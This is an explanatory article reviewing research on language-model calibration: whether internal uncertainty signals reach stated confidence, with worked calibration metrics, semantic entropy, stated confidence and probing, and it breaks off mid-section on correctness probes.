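# Internal uncertainty in language models: why it may not reach the answer, and how to connect the two

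## The argument and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models and sometimes produce fluent but false statements, usually called hallucinations. A false statement does less damage when it comes with a warning, so researchers have studied whether the certainty a model expresses tracks its chance of being right. One narrower idea in that research is that the network often contains information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong, but this information doesn't reach the text.

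The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy (2025) illustrated the idea with a made-up name in *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a lecture for a general audience. He asked Falcon 7B, a small model that was already a few years old, who Orson Kovats was, then repeated the same question twice. The answers described Kovats first as an American science fiction writer, then as a character from a 1950s television show, and then as a former minor league baseball player. None of them expressed any doubt.

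Karpathy's explanation begins with the example conversations that people write to turn a raw model into an assistant. In these, questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise?" and "Who is Genghis Khan?" get confident, correct replies, because the person writing the reply knew the answer or looked it up. The model learns to reproduce this style, so it also gives a confident biography when asked about an unknown name. Yet something inside the network may still signal that the name is unfamiliar. Karpathy asks his audience to imagine a neuron, one of the network's simple computing units, that becomes active when the model is uncertain. He suggests that nobody has "wired up" this neuron to the words "I don't know".

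Later in *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy describes the neuron as one "that we presume exists". He thinks it probably does because training on examples of "I don't know" works. That is indirect evidence at best, since such training might build a new detector of unfamiliar names rather than connect an existing one. The demonstration is also dated. When Karpathy put the question to the ChatGPT of early 2025 and told it not to search the web, it replied that there was no well-known figure of that name.

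John Schulman, like Karpathy a co-founder of OpenAI, made a version of this argument before the lecture, and it has since moved into the research literature. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models state their confidence badly because the process that generates text fails to read out a signal that is already there. On that view, the task is to repair the readout, which should be easier than teaching a model from scratch how reliable it is.

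### Five premises

The argument runs together several claims that different experiments would test:

1. What models say about their certainty tracks correctness poorly.
2. Their activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text, carry a better signal.
3. The model does not pass that signal on to its words.
4. The way developers train models explains why it does not.
5. Because the signal exists, connecting it to the words takes little training or none.

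Karpathy touches on all five within about ten minutes. He reaches the last when he describes how Meta added examples of "I don't know" to the training data of its Llama 3 models.

Some of these claims can be true without the others. Premise 1 could be true because the network contains nothing that separates its good answers from its bad ones, which would leave nothing to connect. Premise 2 could be true while premise 3 holds for one kind of output and fails for another. For example, a model might decline the right questions and still attach a meaningless "95%" to the ones it answers. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, declined multiple-choice questions in line with its internal confidence signals, which is evidence against premise 3 as a claim about all outputs. *Are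 LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that when an experiment raised the penalty for wrong answers, the models' stated confidence stayed about as well calibrated as before, but they failed to decline when the penalty made declining the better choice. The missing link in that experiment was between two outputs, the stated confidence and the decision to decline, which is not the link Karpathy had in mind.

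One result is also hard to reconcile with premise 4. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found that the assistants' confidence followed correctness more closely. If assistant training in itself kept internal uncertainty from reaching the answer, their confidence should have followed correctness less closely. A more careful version of the premise would have to specify which kinds of training have this effect.

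Premise 5 does not follow from premise 2, although the two usually occur together. An outside classifier trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong may be able to extract information from the activations that the model's own later computations can't easily use. It is also unclear whether the neuron represents that a name is unfamiliar or that the answer is probably wrong. A model can have learned a lot about a famous athlete and still get the number of championships wrong, and a detector of unfamiliar names would not activate in that case.

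### How a model gets from text to an answer

Models process text as tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. By Karpathy's figures, GPT-4 has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, and "hello world" is two tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. These are the token probabilities. A program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence.

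The random draw explains why Orson Kovats got three different biographies, since several continuations each had some probability and a different one came up each time. It also explains why each biography was coherent. Once the word "author" is in the text, the network computes everything after it as the continuation of a text about an author.

The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vectors using the network's parameters, the billions of numbers set by training. The resulting numbers at each layer and token position are called activations, and a mid-sized open model has a few thousand of them per layer and position. The network computes the token probabilities from the last layer only. This matters for premise 3 because a middle layer may contain information that later layers overwrite,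 or that survives to the last layer without changing which token is likely.

Training has two main stages. In the first, the network adjusts its parameters to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, mostly from the internet. This produces a base model, which Karpathy describes as a very expensive autocomplete. If asked what two plus two is, it may answer and then drift into philosophy, because it is continuing a document. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, and then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the kinds that score highly more likely. Karpathy roughly estimates that post-training on conversations takes three hours, compared with three months for the first stage. Most versions of premise 4 blame post-training.

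### Probes and steering

Nobody can look at several thousand numbers and see doubt in them. The standard instrument for finding it is a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train on activations to predict some property of interest. In the simplest case the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations at some layer and position, and training the probe means finding the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. To test whether the activations predict correctness, a researcher has the model answer a few thousand questions, records the activations, and marks each answer right or wrong. The researcher then fits the probe on some of the questions and tests it on the rest. The model's own weights don't change.

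Researchers differ in what they give the probe as input and what they train it to predict. Miao and Ungar use the activations at a single position. One quantity they predict is the share of 50 attempts at a question that the model gets right, so the probe outputs a graded estimate. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) combine the activations across the whole stretch of text, for instance by averaging them, because any one position holds only a compressed version of what came before.

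A successful probe shows that the activations contain an internal signal, meaning information that predicts whether the answer is right, regardless of whether the model uses it. The probe is trained on answers labeled right or wrong, so it will use anything in the activations that correlates with errors. If a model is weak at law, a probe that only detects legal vocabulary will predict mistakes fairly well, but it would be hard to justify calling that the model's own uncertainty.

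Steering tests for something closer to cause and effect. The researcher picks a direction in the space of activations and adds it while the model is generating:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push along it; a negative value pushes the other way. To find a direction for stated confidence, Miao and Ungar gave a model the same questions under eleven prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence. They then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from the average for high ratings. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B stated a mean confidence of 64.7% without steering, 99.0% with $\alpha = 0.75$ and 23.1% with $\alpha = -0.75$. This direction therefore helps produce the stated confidence, but the result doesn't show that it contains information about whether the answer is right.

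### Where uncertainty can appear

Tao and colleagues sort the methods of estimating a model's uncertainty into five classes. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) treats abstention, which means declining to answer, as another way to express uncertainty, alongside hedges and numbers. Adding abstention to the five classes gives six places to look for a model's uncertainty.

| Place | What a researcher reads there | What it requires |
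|---|---|---|
| Activations | A probe's estimate that the answer is right | Access to the network's internals, and marked answers to train on |
| Token probabilities | How probable the tokens of the answer were | Access to the probabilities |
| Repeated samples | How much the answers to one question disagree | Several runs of the same question |
| Stated confidence, as a number | "90%", or 4 on a scale of 5 | A prompt that asks for it |
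| Stated confidence, as a hedge | "probably", "might" | A person or a second model to judge the wording |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | Nothing beyond the answer |

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* shows how different ways of expressing uncertainty can be interchangeable. Each test item is a short story followed by a yes-or-no question. If the story settles the question, the model should answer with a plain "is". If it doesn't, the model could appropriately use "might", say "I don't know", or give a score near the bottom of a scale from 1 to 5.

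Tao and colleagues combine token probabilities into one confidence value in a common way, by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's $n$ tokens and taking the $n$th root. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a product of 0.36, which gives a confidence of about 0.71. This value depends on the answer's exact wording. "An American author" and "a writer from the United States" make the same claim but compete for probability, so splitting probability between them can lower the score even when the model is not uncertain about the fact. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) makes the more general point that such a score need not be the probability that the answer is correct.

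In the Kovats case, three runs produced three incompatible biographies, which is strong evidence that the model had no information about Kovats. Someone who asks only once sees one biography, so they can't see the inconsistency.

### Scoring confidence on ten answers

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers usually report calibration with three numbers, and an example shows what each one measures. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. In one version, it states 90% confidence in every answer. In another, it states 80% confidence in five answers, four of which are right, and 40% confidence in the other five, two of which are right.

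The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

When all ten answers have a confidence of 90%, they fall into one bin, and the ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.30. In the second version, four of the five answers at 80% are correct, as are two of the five at 40%. Accuracy equals confidence in both bins, so the ECE is zero.

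AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. When every answer gets 90%, all 24 pairs are ties and the AUROC is 12/24 = 0.50, the same as guessing. In the second version, the four right answers at 80% have higher confidence than the three wrong answers at 40%, which makes 12 pairs that count in full. There are ten ties, 4 × 1 = 4 at 80% and 2 × 3 = 6 at 40%, which together count as 5. In the remaining two pairs the wrong answer has higher confidence, so they count as 0. The AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

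The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. With 90% stated for every answer, each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. In the second version, the answers at 80% add 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 and those at 40% add 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16 = 1.20, so the score is 2.00/10 = 0.20. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right, stating $p$ gives an expected score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. This is lowest at $p = q$, so stating a probability above or below the true chance makes the expected score worse.

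Two more ways of rating the same ten answers show why one number is not enough.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 95% on five (four right), 85% on five (two right) | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

A flat 60% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help someone decide which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026) reports the three measures together for this reason. The ratings of 95% and 85% are as far off on average as a flat 90%, but they rank the answers in the same order as the best-calibrated row. AUROC depends only on this order, and Sarfati and colleagues point out that stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change it. A correction fitted on past answers can turn 95% into 80% and 85% into 40%, so a miscalibrated signal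 with a good AUROC is fairly easy to repair. This kind of correction can't rank answers that all have the same rating.

All three measures compare confidence with the facts. Faithful confidence, by contrast, is stated confidence that agrees with the model's internal signal. If the signal corresponds to a 40% chance of being right and the model states 40%, the statement is faithful, even if such answers are right 70% of the time. The flat 60% above is calibrated, but it would be unfaithful if the signal varied from one answer to the next. Premise 1 concerns calibration and discrimination, while premise 3 concerns faithfulness, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

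In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B a thousand trivia questions and had it state a confidence with each answer. The model got 57.2% right but gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, much like the flat 90% in the example, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. On the same questions, the entropy of the token probabilities at the first token, which measures how evenly they spread over the candidates, had an AUROC of 0.701. Linear probes scored 0.805 in the configuration Cacioli treats as primary, and between 0.619 and 0.837 across the six configurations of layer and position. Premises 1 and 2 predict this ordering. However, the result comes from one independent researcher and one model far smaller than those behind commercial assistants, and the probes were trained on 2,000 other questions with marked answers.

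## What the outputs reveal: token probabilities, repeated answers and stated confidence

In Cacioli's experiment, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, while its token probabilities separated them moderately well. Whether premise 1 (that what models say about their certainty tracks correctness poorly) holds therefore depends on which output a researcher measures. It also depends on whether the model is a base model or an assistant.

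### Token probabilities on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions offer the simplest test because the answer is a single letter. A researcher shows the model a question with its options and reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, did this at Anthropic with base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and a few solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The models were much better at comparing the given answers than at recognizing that all of them were wrong, which is closer to what a model has to do to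 admit ignorance.

OpenAI ran the same kind of test on GPT-4 before and after post-training, using part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) show that the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely, while the post-trained model's matched much less well. Researchers still cite these plots as evidence that post-training damages calibration. Calibration could also differ widely between models from the same company. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5's answers were right only 55% of the time.

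The damage from post-training may be fairly shallow. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers determine the reward. Its calibration looked very poor. They then changed the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities. At temperature $T$, each probability $p_i$ becomes

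$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

so a $T$ above 1 moves probability from the favorite to the other options. With two options and $T = 2.5$, for example, 99% becomes 86% and 95% becomes 76%. That one setting largely repaired the calibration on three different tests. RLHF had apparently exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could undo.

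More recent open models show the same drop in calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They ran the post-trained versions with and without the chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. On average, the ECE was 0.158 higher for the post-trained models with the template than for the base models. Post-training accounted for 0.131 of this increase and the template for 0.027, while accuracy rose slightly at both steps. The increase varied a lot between models. The ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

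*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents as a general rule that this training hurts calibration even when it improves accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with Tao and colleagues' finding that the confidence of Qwen3 models followed correctness more closely after post-training. But in the MMLU comparison, the ECE of Qwen3 4B rose from about 0.04 to 0.24. Both results could be right if post-training improved how a model ranks its answers but pushed the probabilities too high. The MMLU comparison can't settle this because it reports ECE and Brier scores, neither of which isolates the ranking.

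### Asking a model about its own answer

Open questions have no answer letters whose probabilities can be compared, so Kadavath and colleagues turned each answer into a new question. Suppose the model has answered that George Washington was the first president of the United States. The researchers put the question and this answer into a new prompt, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability the model gives to "A". They call this probability P(True).

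P(True) requires no extra training, but without examples in the prompt it was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. With 20 solved examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. On short-answer tasks, it improved further when the prompt also listed five answers the model had sampled for the same question. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 from the 52-billion-parameter model were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

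Kadavath and colleagues also defined P(IK), short for the probability that "I know". Before the model has written an answer, P(IK) estimates whether it will get the question right. To train it, they had the model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the target for that question was 20/30. They added a new output to the network and trained the whole network to predict the target from the question alone.

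On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. Its performance on other kinds of question was mixed. On arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia had an excellent AUROC of 0.928 but a Brier score of 0.194. So it could tell easier sums from harder ones but gave them the wrong probabilities. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training questions reduced the Brier score to 0.042. On Lambada, a story-completion test, the trivia-only version had an AUROC of only 0.606 and gave low scores to almost every question.

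P(IK) is weak evidence about premise 1, since a model doesn't produce it until someone trains it to. It is better evidence that a network can learn to estimate its own reliability, though it may reflect how hard a question is for models in general instead of what this particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing two models of similar ability with different training data. Each model predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's.

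### From the probability of a string to the probability of a meaning

In sentence-length answers, different wordings of the same claim compete for probability. To get the probability that the model will give Canberra as the answer, one has to add up the probabilities of all the strings that mean this:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s$ is a string and $c$ is the set of strings that share a meaning. Researchers cannot list all these strings, so they estimate the sum from a sample of answers.

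Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this idea to find what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. The three biographies of Orson Kovats are a good example. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times at temperature 1, changing only the random seed.
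2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model checks whether one answer implies another and whether the second also implies the first. If both hold, the two answers go into the same group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which is highest when the answers spread evenly over many meanings and zero when they all agree.

The check in the second step has to take the question into account. "Paris" alone implies nothing about France, but in reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as a full sentence. The formula for the third step is

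$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

Farquhar and colleagues estimated $P(c \mid x)$ from the token probabilities of the sampled answers. They also tried a discrete version that instead uses the share of samples in each group. It performed about as well and works on a commercial model that returns only text.

Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times, in different words each time. Seven of the answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. If a program treats them as ten different strings, each has a share of one tenth, and the entropy is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats (the unit of entropy under the natural logarithm). This is the highest value that ten samples can produce. Grouped by meaning, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is

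$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

An entropy of 0.80 nats is equivalent to a choice between about 2.2 equally likely meanings. Most of the apparent uncertainty was about how to phrase the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' final activations. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy has an advantage here because it doesn't need to be trained on marked answers.

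"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" concludes that language models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know." This is very close to Karpathy's argument. However, the evidence is the spread across ten answers, which a separate program collects and groups. This doesn't show that the network computes anything like that spread when it answers once.

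### Why base models are often calibrated

Some evidence suggests that base models have an advance estimate of how their answers will spread. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In the example above, the confidence in Canberra would be 0.7. They used this measure in more than 650 calibration tests on models from four families. Base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated in nearly all the tests where they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence.

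Base models are not explicitly trained to be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain their calibration as a side effect of learning to predict text. Suppose a base model puts 70% on its most likely meaning for some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could improve its predictions with a simple rule that moves some of the probability elsewhere whenever the top meaning has 70%. Training rewards better predictions, so the model should already have learned rules this simple.

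However, the model produces its answer one token at a time. To lower the probability of every wording of "Canberra", it has to adjust the probabilities for the first token, before it has written anything. It can only do this if it can already estimate which answer it will give. The theory therefore predicts calibration when a model can estimate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the correct one. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve it. They have only weaker proofs for the other steps, so they call the full mechanism a conjecture.

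They tested it by training a small add-on to Qwen2.5 base models. The add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's final answers to school mathematics problems directly from the question. Models whose add-on predicted well were also better calibrated. This modestly supports premise 2, since it suggests that the necessary information is there or easy to compute before the answer begins.

The same theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers rather than training the model to match the distribution of real text. In the experiments, many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs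 of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated.

However, training on examples may also harm calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made several open models visibly overconfident on MMLU, whichever instruction dataset their developers had used. It also found that calibration worsened in models trained only on examples. The two studies may not contradict each other, because one measured calibration on the letters of a multiple-choice test and the other on the meanings of sampled answers. For now, it seems safer to say that post-training often harms the calibration of token probabilities than to blame a particular method.

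Reasoning before answering can also break calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately, but underconfident when they worked through school mathematics problems step by step. The most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different one. If 60% of the attempts at a problem agree and answers like this are right nearly every time, the agreement understates how reliable the answer is. With post-trained models, step-by-step reasoning led to underconfidence on the school problems and overconfidence on harder, competition-style mathematics.

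### When agreement between answers misleads

Some questions have many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. About three quarters of those integers are composite, so a model that picked at random would be right about that often. A model that understands the question might give ten different composite numbers in ten runs. All ten answers would be correct, but their semantic entropy would still be 2.30 nats. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish between uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge and uncertainty inherent in the question.

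Grouping the answers can also fail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 Chat 70B sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes only 1998. The second language model, which grouped the answers by meaning, put these in different groups because the year doesn't imply the day. Semantic entropy therefore flagged a confabulation, even though the answers agreed on the year and the reference answer was 1998. Whether the difference matters depends on what the user wanted to know, which semantic entropy doesn't measure.

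Consistent errors are a more serious problem. If a model has absorbed a common misconception and names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten runs, its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of confabulation and say that the method doesn't detect them. Their AUROC of 0.790 still counts these errors because it covers all wrong answers. They take the score as a sign that arbitrary errors made up a large share of the mistakes in the models they tested. Those models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards. As a model learns more facts, its remaining errors could become less arbitrary, and sampling would then catch a smaller share of them.

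Post-training may make this worse by narrowing what a model produces. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared how often models produced each option with a target distribution. It measured the mismatch as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the target is an even split between two options and a model picks one 90% of the time, the distance is 0.4. Instruction-tuned versions were further from the target than their base models, by an average of 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models weren't reliable either, and all of them failed the targets with five options.

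This is only indirect evidence about semantic entropy, because following a prescribed distribution is a different task from answering a factual question. But it fits the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in post-trained models. If post-training pushes a model toward one answer, ten matching samples are weaker evidence of knowledge than they would be from a base model. They can still help rank answers, as they did for the six chat models, but the share of matching samples can't be treated as a probability without checking it against marked answers.

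### The numbers that models state

Most users see neither token probabilities nor repeated samples, but they can ask the model how sure it is. The confidence it states tends to be high. By 2024, Xiong and colleagues had found that most confidence scores from language models fell between 80% and 100%. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) starts from this result. Ferdous showed two small models photographs of food, asked them to choose the dish from four options, and progressively degraded the images with blur, compression, glare and other defects.

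One model, Qwen2-VL-2B, stated an average confidence between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. With strong motion blur, it got 93% of the answers right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.96 for its average token probability. Premise 1 predicts this gap if "what models say" means only their words. But each condition had about 100 images, so both AUROCs depend on only about seven wrong answers. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a usable confidence figure in one of five trial attempts and otherwise just named the dish.

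The results on the darkest images complicate the claim in Ferdous's title. On these, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its stated confidence was still 87%. Token probability fell by only 0.057, and its AUROC of 0.62 was statistically indistinguishable from chance. The temperature setting that improved calibration on most of the images worsened it on the darkest ones, raising the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. Token probabilities therefore gave little evidence that the model "knew" in the condition where a warning would have been most useful.

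In a broader comparison for text, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the model each of the four options to an MMLU question as a proposed answer and measured its confidence in several ways. The table gives the ECE for P(True) and for the confidence that the model states as a percentage. The assistants are the post-trained versions in their usual chat format.

| Model | P(True), base model | P(True), assistant | Stated percentage, base model | Stated percentage, assistant |
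|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Stated percentages were worse calibrated than P(True) in every row, before and after post-training. The gap in the base models is surprising. Before post-training, Gemma 3 4B had almost perfect calibration on P(True) but an ECE of 0.46 on stated percentages, so post-training can't have caused the mismatch in that model. A base model has had little training in rating its own answers, so its percentages may mean very little. Still, the gap is a problem for any version of premise 4 that attributes the mismatch to post-training alone.

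The assistant version of Gemma 3 4B is a different kind of exception. Its P(True) was almost as badly calibrated as its stated percentage, so using token probabilities instead would have helped very little.

The ECE values in the table are high partly because of how the test works. Only one of the four proposed answers to each question is right, so a model that states 95% for every proposal has an ECE of |0.25 − 0.95| = 0.70, which is about what several of the assistants scored. These models therefore endorse nearly any answer they are given, but they aren't necessarily 70 points too confident in the answers they would have chosen themselves.

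This difference in method may also help explain a conflict with older work. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their token probabilities, the reverse of the order in the table. Ferdous notes that this result made stated confidence the default in much of the later work on models that handle images. Neither ordering seems to hold for all models and prompts.

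Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that stated confidence depends on whose answer it appears to be, which has no bearing on correctness. They showed a model the same question and answer, with the answer placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True) and 18 points for stated percentages. When the model chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", the difference was 27 points. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced overconfidence without retraining.

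Kadavath and colleagues suspected something similar in 2022, when they noticed that models were worse at judging their own samples than answers written by people. Their explanation was that a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible. This can't explain the later result, because the answer there is identical in both versions and only the apparent author changes. The chat template marks whose answer it is, and this evidently affects post-trained models' judgments somewhat.

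### Hedges, and confidence that is faithful without being calibrated

People rarely ask for a percentage. In ordinary use, the only sign of doubt is a word such as "probably", and the absence of such a word reads as certainty. Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared this wording with the model's own consistency. Their measure uses the gap between two quantities. Decisiveness is how firmly the response asserts a claim, and intrinsic confidence is how sure the model is of that claim. For a single claim $A$, the gap is

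$$\bigl|\text{decisiveness}(A) - \text{confidence}(A)\bigr|$$

and a smaller gap means a more faithful response. If a model states flatly that Canberra is the capital, with a decisiveness of 1, and its intrinsic confidence is 0.7, the gap is 0.3. A response of "probably Canberra" would reduce it to around zero, if readers take "probably" to mean about 70%.

With ordinary prompts, nearly all the models that Yona and colleagues tested answered decisively, even when their intrinsic uncertainty was high. Prompts that asked for uncertainty sometimes produced hedges, but these were poorly matched to the claims with high uncertainty. The second finding matters more for premise 1. If models simply never hedged, an instruction to hedge might be enough, but hedges on the wrong claims give the reader no way to know which ones to check. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the mismatch may be larger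 or smaller now.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses the same framework and defines a model's internal uncertainty as how likely the model is to generate conflicting answers. The invented cases in the table show that, by this measure, confidence can be faithful but not calibrated, or the reverse. In each row, the model states the given confidence for a large group of similar questions.

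| Samples that agree | Answers that are right | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | No | Yes |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 98% | 60% | No | Yes |

The second row resembles the overconfident assistants that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, and the last row resembles their base models reasoning step by step. In both cases, a model could report its consistency exactly and still mislead the user. The third row is more useful, although the stated 60% doesn't match the model's consistency. A developer could produce this behavior by training the model on its record of past mistakes.

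All of this uses agreement between samples to measure the model's internal state. A probe on the activations might give a different number for the same answer, which could change whether the wording counts as faithful. Agreement also doesn't detect consistent errors, so a model that wrongly names Sydney in every sample, without hedging, has a gap of zero between its stated and measured confidence.

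## Evidence that activations carry a signal of being right or wrong

Repeated sampling cannot detect an error that a model makes every time. A probe on the activations might detect it, because researchers train the probe to predict whether answers are right, not whether they agree with each other. Most published probing results support premise 2, the claim that activations carry better information about correctness than the model's words do. But a probe can also predict errors from things other than doubt, such as how obscure a question is, so a good score doesn't necessarily show that the probe has detected doubt.

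### Building a correctness probe

Most correctness probes are logistic regressions, which turn the weighted sum of activations into a probability. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, mostly used datasets with 10,000 questions for training and another 10,000 for testing. A program labeled each answer 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), usually by searching the text for the reference answer, and the researchers left out refusals. They chose the layer that worked best on a separate set of validation questions. For activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, the probe's estimate that the answer is right is

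$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

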